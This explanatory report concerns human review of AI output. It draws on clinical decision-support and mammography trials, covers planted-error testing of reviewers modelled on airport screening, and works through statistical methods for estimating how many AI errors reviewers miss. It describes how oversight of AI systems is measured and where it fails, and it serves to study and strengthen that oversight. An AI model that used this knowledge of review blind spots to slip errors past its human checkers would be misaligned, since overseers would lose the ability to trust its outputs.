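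That standard was not very consistent, since two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would produce. Random disagreement usually hides a real effect, though, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. The panel also saw only the notes, which is a more serious concern. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490 without it. A clinician who examined patients exactly as before but recorded more would have scored better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

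### Alerts that clinicians left unresolved

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one unresolved red alert. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved hardly more of the problems than clinicians who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. To get clinicians to act on them, colleagues gave weekly coaching, and managers showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

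Even 20% is high, because by the end of the study about 35% of visits with the tool produced a red alert at the first check of some category. If few visits first turned red at a later check, clinicians were leaving more than half of those problems unresolved.

The larger gains in diagnosis and treatment came only after the coaching began, although the clinics used GPT-4o throughout. A test of GPT-4o alone would have given much the same score in February as in April. Most of what changed was how the clinics used the model, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so coaching can't explain all of the gains.

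One baby in the group with the tool came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and later died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but the researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw them. This was early in the study, when pop-up alerts did not appear reliably.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with 52 clinical officers randomly assigned to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two family doctors judged each reported problem. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which clinicians had the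 tool. A case counted as a treatment failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

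The direction can reverse like this because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the busiest clinic for other reasons, the unadjusted comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is better, but it is not firm evidence of a benefit because its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

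The trial also included an audit of 1,000 red alerts. A panel of doctors rated 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, followed it partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so a count of ignored alerts would miss at least 484 unjustified responses in which clinicians had followed some or all of the advice.

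### Why fewer errors did not show up as better outcomes

Suppose AI Consult again reduced treatment errors by 13%, every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and each error was equally likely to cause one. Failures would also fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. If an error instead doubled the risk of failure, failures would fall by only 5%. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Under their planning assumptions, detecting a 13% reduction would take roughly 130,000 patients. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

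The tool may do better than this if it mainly prevents the most dangerous errors. But most patients in primary care recover whether or not their treatment was right. In clinics where doctors found fault with half of the treatment, the failure rate was only 2%.

Patients are poor judges of some errors. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. People who wanted an antibiotic and got one may have been satisfied, even if they didn't need it. An outcome measure that relies on patients returning or complaining could therefore make better prescribing look like a failure.

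Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told reporters about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She listened to his chest because of a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. In the trial, doctors again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly. But the researchers found no clear difference in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians gave antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever or diagnosed high blood pressure.

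Finally, the comparison group may have performed unusually well. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it that spring and may have kept what they learned.

### One or two readers in Swedish breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial, 105,934 women had an equal chance of receiving this standard reading or one in which software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography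 Screening*, explain that radiologists read each image without these marks before switching them on. They could therefore form their own view first, although they could see the risk score from the start.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
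| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last two rows come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are the trial's closest measure of uncaught errors. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, given how much reading time the AI saved. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure and may be better.

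The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it overstates the fall in missed cancers. The percentage is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which brings the totals to 420 and 355. Two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed. Either way, each one raises the percentage without reducing the number of interval cancers.

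Not every interval cancer was a reader's mistake. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites earlier research in which 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Others may have been hard to see or not yet present.

### Using the prevalence effect on purpose

The Swedish design was meant to take advantage of the prevalence effect. Radiologists know that cancer is very unlikely in women with low scores and fairly common in women with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues expected this to reduce false alarms by making radiologists more reluctant to recall women with low scores, and to reduce missed cancers by making them more willing to recall women with high scores.

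The AI's scores separated higher-risk mammograms from lower-risk ones well. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms that scored 10, but only six cancers in the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7.

Suppose that 80% of cancers are among the mammograms that score 10, and that without sorting, radiologists would miss 25% of cancers at every score. If sorting reduces the miss rate to 15% for the mammograms that score 10 and doubles it to 50% for the rest, the overall miss rate falls from 25% to 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%, even though radiologists become much worse at finding cancer in most of the mammograms they see. In terms of the covariance rule, sorting makes radiologists most alert where errors are most common.

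The trial didn't measure whether the miss rate rose among mammograms with low scores. But radiologists did not simply accept the high scores. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the AI put in roughly the top 1% for risk, although they were instructed to recall all of them except obvious false alarms.

The radiologists showed no sign of declining vigilance over the 20 months of recruitment. The AI group had 20% more cancers detected than the control group after 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more, though chance may also have contributed. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still develop with time. All 16 radiologists worked at one site, and most were very experienced, so the results may not apply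 to less experienced teams.

### Who checks whom

The effect of trusting an AI depends on what its job is:

| Arrangement | If people trust the AI more | If people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| AI checks a person's work, as at Penda | They correct more of their own errors, and act on more false alarms | They make as many errors as before |
| AI decides where people look, as in Sweden | They look harder at high-risk cases and less hard at the rest | The sorting still decides how many people look at each case |
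| People check the AI's work | They let more of its errors through | They have to do the work again themselves |

A better model does not necessarily make review worse when the AI checks a person's work. Suppose the housing office's staff write the letters themselves and get 60 in 1,000 wrong. An AI flags 80% of these errors and staff correct half of the flagged ones, which leaves 60 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 36 wrong letters. A better AI flags 90% and raises fewer false alarms, so staff take its warnings more seriously and correct 70%, which leaves about 22. Greater trust in the AI helps here, but it would do harm if the AI wrote the letters and staff checked them.

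This arrangement could still fail if staff became careless because they expected the AI to catch their mistakes. In the example, if staff errors rose from 60 to more than 97 in 1,000 letters, more bad letters would go out than with the old AI. At Penda, clinicians seem instead to have learned to avoid mistakes. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. But the study lasted only 11 weeks, and the effect may reverse over a longer period, since doctors who had grown used to AI in colonoscopy did worse without it.

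An AI checker can also give false reassurance. The panel in the 2025 study found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green. Clinicians who treat a green rating as proof that nothing is wrong will stop looking for these errors, and their miss rate will rise for the same reason it does when people check the AI.

Radiology offers a way to limit this risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first reading. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a discussion meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. An office that works this way does not save staff time, because people still have to look at everything.

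Some researchers think the kind of task matters most. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that AI improved doctors' performance in narrow detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, but not in open-ended diagnosis. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Members of the public in the Oxford trial also did much worse than the model they were using.

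But diagnosis at Penda is also open-ended, and the notes there improved. AI Consult reviewed every visit and interrupted when it found a serious problem, so clinicians did not have to know when to ask. This suggests that how clinicians get the AI's help matters as well as the task. The comparison is loose because Penda's clinicians were not doctors and treated real patients, while the GPT-4 trial tested doctors on written cases.

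### The missing comparison between AI versions

Each of these trials compared people with an AI system to people without one. The trial of patient outcomes at Penda used a later release of GPT-4o than the 2025 study, but it measured something different, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the newer release. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara throughout. A hospital can learn from these trials that adding AI helped, but not whether its staff would miss a larger share of errors after an upgrade.

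Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so they could run later versions of the software on them. That would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* makes a similar comparison on Norwegian data. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, version 2.1 gave the top score to 44.5% and version 1.7 to 45.0%. The newer version improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding, like the mammography software that became ten times better on easy cancers.

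With the newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers that would go to a single reader in the Swedish system falls by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. Under the break-even condition, single readers would miss more of these cancers in total only if their miss rate more than doubled. But cancer would also be even rarer among the mammograms they read, and researchers can't measure from stored images how much that would raise their miss rate.

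## Testing reviewers with planted errors before release

Before releasing an upgrade, a developer could estimate how it will change the miss rate by having an institution's staff review drafts from both the old and new models, with known errors planted among them. About 250 to 500 planted errors per model would be enough to estimate each miss rate to within five percentage points. The main drawback is that people find a larger share of errors when extra ones are planted, so a trial will tend to understate the miss rate. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison between two versions of a model, but airports have long tested their security staff in a similar way.

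### Comparing the old model with the new one

Suppose a developer recruits the housing office and several others like it, then randomly assigns each reviewer to letters drafted by either the old model or the new one. Both groups handle the same tenants' requests in the same interface and have the same number of letters to finish each hour. Reviewers earn their normal pay, because bonuses for catching planted errors would change the effort that the trial is meant to measure. Random assignment guards against differences due to who took part, which Shi and colleagues could not rule out.

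Managers should tell both groups whatever they would say about a real upgrade. If they would announce that the new model is more accurate, they should also announce it in the trial, because the trust this creates could affect how carefully staff check the model's output.

The test should compare the share of each model's own errors that remain in the letters after approval. Reviewers' opinions of a draft are a poor substitute, because what people think of an output may not predict what they do next. *EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI system that grades teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings that researchers had planted in the AI's output, but they revised their own ratings nearly as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a planted wrong one (21%).

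If staff miss 20% of the old model's errors and 45% of the new model's, and chance can't explain the gap, the separability assumption is false for these two models in this kind of work. If the two rates are equal, the trial hasn't refuted the assumption, but it could have missed a difference smaller than its margin of error.

Reviewers could miss more of the new model's errors because those errors are harder to spot or because staff check its letters less carefully. The developer can separate these causes by planting some identical errors in both groups' letters. Suppose the overall gap in miss rates is 25 points, and the old model's reviewers miss 20% of the shared errors while the new model's reviewers miss 30%. Because the shared errors are identical, that 10-point difference must come from how people check. The other 15 points come from the new model's errors being harder to find. The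 shared errors have to be ones that either model could plausibly make, because a misspelt name, for example, would stand out in letters from a model that never misspells names.

The developer should also log which files reviewers open and how long they spend on each letter. Dissanayake and colleagues went further and recorded programmers' gaze and physiological signals. Such records help distinguish a reviewer who never looked from one who looked and missed the problem, which confidence ratings can't do.

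### Planted weapons in airport baggage

The idea of testing reviewers with planted errors predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about checking the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many airports now use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

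Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues ran the largest study of whether these tests measure anything useful, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their catch rate.

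However, screeners found 79% of the real items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted images, so the planted images overstated how well screeners detect real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats, which are harder to detect on average. This suggests that model developers can use planted errors more reliably to compare two models than to estimate either miss rate exactly. Even the comparison can fail if the planted errors are more realistic for one model than for the other.

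The catch rate for planted images also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones once the average catch rate approaches 90%, because it is hard to tell good screeners from average ones when nearly everyone passes.

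### Choosing the errors

The best planted errors are real mistakes by the model under test. An unreleased model has no record of workplace mistakes, so the developer has to run it on the offices' recent requests and pay experts to mark the drafts. Yin and colleagues suggest using corrected past mistakes or altered outputs, but both have drawbacks.

Planting only the kinds of mistakes that staff have corrected before can underestimate how many they miss, because the record of corrections leaves out the mistakes they overlooked. The housing office's old model made 60 spelling mistakes, all of which staff caught, and misapplied 40 rules, half of which they caught, so the record contains 60 spelling mistakes and 20 misapplied rules. If the developer plants errors in those proportions and staff check as before, they will miss 12.5% of them, although the true miss rate is 20%. The trial therefore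 needs errors that earlier reviewers overlooked. Evans and colleagues did this in their mammogram study, where some of the 50 cancers came from scans that a radiologist had originally read as normal but on which the study's radiologist could see the cancer in retrospect.

Altered outputs are easier to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. They judged that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

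Planted errors can be easier to spot than the errors a model makes. If someone changes the weekly rent in a letter but leaves the old annual total, reviewers can find the error without opening the tenant's file. A model that misread the file would probably have got both figures wrong. To check for this problem, testers can give the letters to people who can't see the files and ask them to pick out those with planted errors. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors are too easy to recognise, unless the model's own errors are equally conspicuous.

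The mix of planted errors matters as much as their realism. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's score was two points off, 41% when it was three points off and 55% when it was four. A developer could report a miss rate anywhere from 45% to 71% for the same experts by choosing larger or smaller errors. Developers can avoid this by planting obvious and subtle errors in the proportions in which the model makes them. Reporting a separate miss rate for each kind is better still, because the office can then recalculate the total if its own mix is different. The set should include omissions, such as a missing notice of the right to appeal, because they are especially easy to overlook. Even a varied set may be unrepresentative, and Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the errors planted in the psychology papers match those in real papers.

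Finally, planted errors must never reach a tenant. The office's software can hold each approved letter, check it against a list of planted errors and, if it is on the list, send a correct version instead. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted scans fictitious names and identity numbers and blocked them from the hospital's official results. Radiologists learned that a case was part of the study only when they tried to file a final report calling it abnormal. If a leak would be dangerous, the trial can run on a separate copy of the system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment for testing AI that helps clinicians handle patients' messages. But reviewers may take less care if they know that nobody will receive the messages.

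### How many errors and reviewers a trial needs

To estimate a miss rate m to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a trial needs about

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / d²

errors. For a miss rate near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. The answer is the same for a miss rate near 20%.

The formula assumes that each error is an independent test, but a careless reviewer will miss most of the errors they see. If each reviewer sees k errors and any two results from the same reviewer have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many errors. With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each model needs about 467 errors, or 47 reviewers.

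The airport data suggest that a correlation of 0.1 may be a cautious assumption. Buser and colleagues report how many planted images it took to rank screeners reliably, and their figures imply a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.025. At that level, 270 to 300 errors would be enough. But airports select, train and certify their screeners, so office staff probably differ more from one another. Ten errors per reviewer would be far too few to judge individuals. At the airport, it took roughly 100 planted images per screener to reach the usual minimum standard of reliability, and about twice as many to reach the standard recommended for decisions that affect someone's job.

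Reusing errors saves experts' time but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the developer has only 50 different errors and shows each to about nine reviewers. If results for the same error have a correlation of 0.2, because some errors are hard for everyone, the margin of error grows from five points to about seven.

Comparing two models takes somewhat more data than describing one. The trial needs about 550 planted errors per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, again assuming ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1. Detecting a rise from 20% to 45% would take about 100 per model.

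It is much harder to establish whether uncaught errors went up or down. Suppose the new model makes half as many errors as the old one, so uncaught errors stay level if the miss rate doubles, and the trial finds that the miss rate rose from 20% to 40%. With 467 errors per model, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is a factor of about 1.5 to 2.7, so uncaught errors could have fallen by as much as a quarter or risen by as much as a third. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 10% either way would take around 4,400 errors per model. A trial large enough to refute the separability assumption may therefore be about ten times too small to show whether the upgrade increased uncaught errors.

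Even the basic estimate takes much more work without planted errors. At a natural error rate of 1%, a trial would need about 24,600 outputs to include 246 errors, and experts would have to mark every output to find them. If a tenth of the outputs contain a planted error, 2,460 outputs are enough, and the developer knows in advance where those errors are.

### Rarer errors and longer sessions

The trial measures the miss rate at two error rates, one for each model. To learn how the miss rate depends on the error rate, the developer can add groups of reviewers whose letters contain errors at other rates. Every group should see the same kinds of error from the same model, so that only the frequency of errors differs. The table shows the work involved if each group sees 467 errors and each letter takes five minutes to review.

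| Share of letters with an error | Letters to review | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,335 | 195 |
| 10% | 4,670 | 389 |
| 5% | 9,340 | 778 |
| 1% | 46,700 | 3,892 |

Planting errors removes the need for experts to find them, but reviewers still have to read all the correct letters in between. The group whose error rate is closest to a good model's therefore requires the most reading. Evans and colleagues similarly ruled out a laboratory test of mammogram reading at realistic cancer rates because radiologists would have had to read thousands of normal scans.

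A developer can reduce the total reading by recruiting more reviewers and giving each one fewer letters. With two errors per reviewer instead of ten, the 1% group needs about 27,000 letters instead of 46,700. That would take 135 reviewers reading 200 letters each, or about 17 hours per person. Experts must also remove the model's own mistakes from these letters beforehand, or the true error rate will be higher than intended.

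Before paying any people, a developer could cheaply run an experiment like Lijo's with AI reviewers to find faulty planted errors or choose which error rates to test. The results wouldn't replace data on staff.

Test sessions should last as long as real review sessions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, notes in a newsletter that performance can decline within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. It cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload got worse after ten minutes. European Union rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance changes over time.

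If housing staff review letters all afternoon, a 20-minute test would miss most of any decline in their ability to catch errors. The developer should spread the planted errors across the whole session and randomise their order, so the hard ones don't happen to come last. It should also let staff work with their assigned model for a few weeks before planting any errors, so habits from the old model have time to fade.

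### How the results could mislead

Planting errors makes errors more common, which makes people better at finding them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, adding extra screens with a known target raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The miss rate fell from 32.0% to 24.4%, so a trial that relied on the second figure would underestimate uncaught errors by about a quarter. (The extra screens doubled the share of screens with a target, from 20% to 40%.)

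The benefit also depended on what the researchers planted. When every extra target was a T, students became no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked at about as many items as before, but looked first at those resembling the more frequently planted target. If this also happens with letters to tenants, planting mostly wrong rent figures will make staff look at the rent but leave them no better at noticing a misapplied rule. The participants were undergraduates looking for shapes, so we don't know how large the effect would be in an office.

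Keeping planted errors rare limits the distortion but takes a long time. Suppose the new model gets 2% of letters wrong and the developer plants errors in another 0.5%. Planting 467 errors would then take 93,400 letters, nearly eight years' work for an office that sends 1,000 a month. A faster method is to use copies of past letters, correct the model's own mistakes and plant just enough errors to restore the 2% rate. That takes about 23,000 letters and doesn't raise the error rate, but staff will know the letters are copies. The developer could also test several planting rates and extrapolate to the model's natural error rate, but each rate requires several hundred more planted errors.

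Planting errors can also make reviewers quicker to object without making them better at telling good work from bad. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested planted cases in two laboratory simulations of breast screening. They found evidence that people used a different standard for reporting a tumour than they did under ordinary double reading, but no convincing evidence that they were more sensitive. Becker and colleagues, by contrast, saw no increase in false alarms. A trial should therefore count the correct letters that reviewers wrongly change. This takes little extra work if experts have already marked the letters. The airport system in Buser and colleagues' study couldn't produce an equivalent count because it didn't separate false alarms from bags rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.

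People may also check more carefully because they know someone is watching. The remedy is to get their consent well in advance and not tell them which items are planted. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed in writing to take part. Each saw only about eight planted cases in nine months, and none reported recognising one. But a developer may not have nine months, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart. To finish sooner without planting cases more often, the developer would need many more reviewers. The researchers also had to invent patient records and keep these separate from real records, which they call challenging.

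An office could check how much this matters by running a few covert tests, as airports do. For example, a colleague could pose as a tenant and submit a request the model is known to get wrong. That tests the whole process, including steps the trial leaves out, but each test takes far more effort than planting an error in a letter.

Hired testers are quicker to recruit than an institution's staff, and Anthropic used 1,053 of them in its permission study. But they don't know the tenants, won't have to deal with complaints and may never have done the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, which has left research disconnected from practice. Using real staff solves this problem but takes them away from other work, and the developer has to trust the institution with an unreleased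 model. A compromise that takes less staff time is to run every group with hired testers and repeat only the comparison of old and new models with staff. If the miss rate rises by a similar factor among testers and staff, the testers' other results become more credible.

### Government tests with human users

The closest public programme is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its design document describes field tests in which several thousand people would use AI over multiple sessions, under test or control conditions. The pilot covered a narrower range of tasks than an institution would need. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The evaluation combined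 tests of the model alone, deliberate attempts to make it fail and field tests with people.

The pilot collected expert annotators' judgements of the conversations and testers' own perceptions (NIST, 2025). These can show whether an application gave bad answers and whether people liked it, but they don't give a miss rate, because testers can't report errors they never noticed.

A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute is a senior author of the more directly relevant study by Shi and colleagues. The study gives separate figures for the items a model got wrong, which is close to what a reviewer trial needs. However, it compared kinds of AI help, not an older and a newer version of the same model.

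In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. A developer could adapt ARIA's field tests by giving the new model to the test group and the old one to the control group. It would plant errors in both models' output and count how many each group leaves in its finished work.

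## Measuring uncaught errors after release

A trial with planted errors gives the housing office a forecast. To measure how many wrong letters reach tenants, the office has to recheck letters it has already sent. One expert could recheck a random 500 in about two weeks, which would give a rough but usable estimate. Institutions commonly rely on complaints and incident reports instead, which can miss half or more of the problems. If they measured their uncaught errors and published the results, anyone could check a developer's forecasts against them. But privacy promises, legal risk and cost discourage sharing, and the main US and EU rules on monitoring AI don't appear to require anyone to count the errors that reviewers miss.

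### Why uncaught errors leave no record

A wrong letter that staff approved looks the same on file as a correct one, so the office usually has to rely on complaints to find errors. Tenants are more likely to complain about a rent figure that is too high than about one that is too low. Complaints also take time to arrive, so a model adopted two months ago will look better than its predecessor because fewer of its errors have been reported.

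The inspector general of the US health department found that 299 of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 suffered harm during their care. Its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined whether the hospitals' own systems contained these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 events. Of these, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% were included. For 46% of the missing events, the article reports, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

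These events were not AI errors, and many were not errors at all, since better care would have prevented only 43% of the harm. But hospital records were even less complete in 2012, when HHS OIG found that they missed 86% of such events. Regulators see even fewer, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that the rules required them to report.

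### Random re-examination

The most direct way to measure u is to have experts recheck a random sample of approved letters. If they find 6 errors in 500 letters, the estimate of u is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.6%. The manager had forecast 0.4%. If that were the true rate, six or more errors would turn up in less than 2% of such samples, so the forecast was probably too low. But the old model's rate of 2% lies inside the interval, so the office can't be sure the new model has helped.

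Smaller samples can mislead. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software failures, rechecked three samples of 200 reports that its initial filter had excluded and found 0, 3 and 1 wrongly excluded reports. Anyone who checked only the first sample might have concluded that the filter made no mistakes.

The office can combine the sample with its record of corrections to estimate p and m. Suppose staff corrected errors in 1.5% of drafts and the experts find that another 1.2% were released with errors. The model's error rate was then 2.7%, and staff missed 44% of its errors (1.2 / 2.7). The office must count only corrections of errors, not changes of style. If staff throw some drafts away, it must multiply the 1.2% by the share of drafts they approved, because u is a share of all outputs.

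Experts can save time by checking more cases where they expect errors, as long as they weight the results afterwards. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) rechecked 90 of 1,400 cybersecurity task labels and deliberately oversampled suspicious ones. Two of the 90 (2.2%) were wrong. Both came from a group of 149 labels, of which the reviewers had checked 25, so the weighted estimate is (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%. According to the paper, groups in which the reviewers found no errors may still contain some.

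The experts will also miss some errors. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), two AI models, Sonnet and Opus, independently rechecked 300 numbers that AI writing agents had added or changed in 40 drafts. Both models marked 13 as wrong, about 4%, and they differed on another 9. A person who recomputed some of the numbers from the raw files passed 6 of those 13 as correct. Three of the six came from one file, where the person had accepted a written description of the results as evidence, so the office's experts should work from the tenant's file and not from a summary of it. If the experts also caught only 7 errors in 13, the 1.2% error rate they found would correspond to a true rate of about 2.2%.

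Some institutions can't review every output. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software send people every output with a confidence score below some threshold, plus a small random sample of the rest. The threshold rises when a spot check of that sample finds an error, so people review more, and falls slightly when they find an error in an output scored below it. In the long run, the share of the AI's errors that nobody reviews settles at a chosen target, such as 10%, even if the confidence scores are poor.

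The proof assumes that reviewers correct every error they look at. If they miss 20% of those errors, the overall miss rate is about 28% (10% + 90% × 20%). The guarantee also takes longer to apply when errors are rare. With spot checks on 5% of outputs, it takes more than 400 errors to guarantee a result within five percentage points of the target. At 20 wrong drafts a month, the housing office would wait over a year and a half for that guarantee.

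### Double review

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors both of them missed, using a method that ecologists call capture–recapture. Suppose both read the same 1,000 drafts without seeing each other's corrections. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 30 they found imply a total of

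40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two reviewers found 50 different errors between them, so about 10 remain. From this one exercise, the office learns that p is about 6%, that the first reviewer misses a third of errors and the second misses half, and that u after both reviews is about 1%. Chance alone makes the estimate of u uncertain, and about 4 to 25 errors could plausibly remain.

The calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. For instance, the drafts might contain 40 more errors that neither reviewer could have noticed because the request left out a fact. The reviewers' counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high.

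In the two audits in *PaperAnchor*, Sonnet and Opus found 13 errors in common and disagreed about nine other numbers. Even if all nine were wrong, the method would estimate that there were fewer than two errors that neither model caught. That estimate may be too low, because both models come from Anthropic and models from one company tend to share blind spots. The estimate is more credible when the reviewers work differently, for example when one is a person and the other is a model from a different company.

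### Staged release

Neither method shows whether the new model caused a change in u. Uncaught errors might rise in April because the annual rent increase produces more complicated letters. In a staged release, the office randomly chooses when each team gets the new model. With twelve teams, it could switch two each month and have experts recheck letters from every team throughout. Comparing teams on the old and new models in the same month removes the effect of the season. The office can also see whether uncaught errors increase as teams get used to the new model, because some teams will have used it for longer than others.

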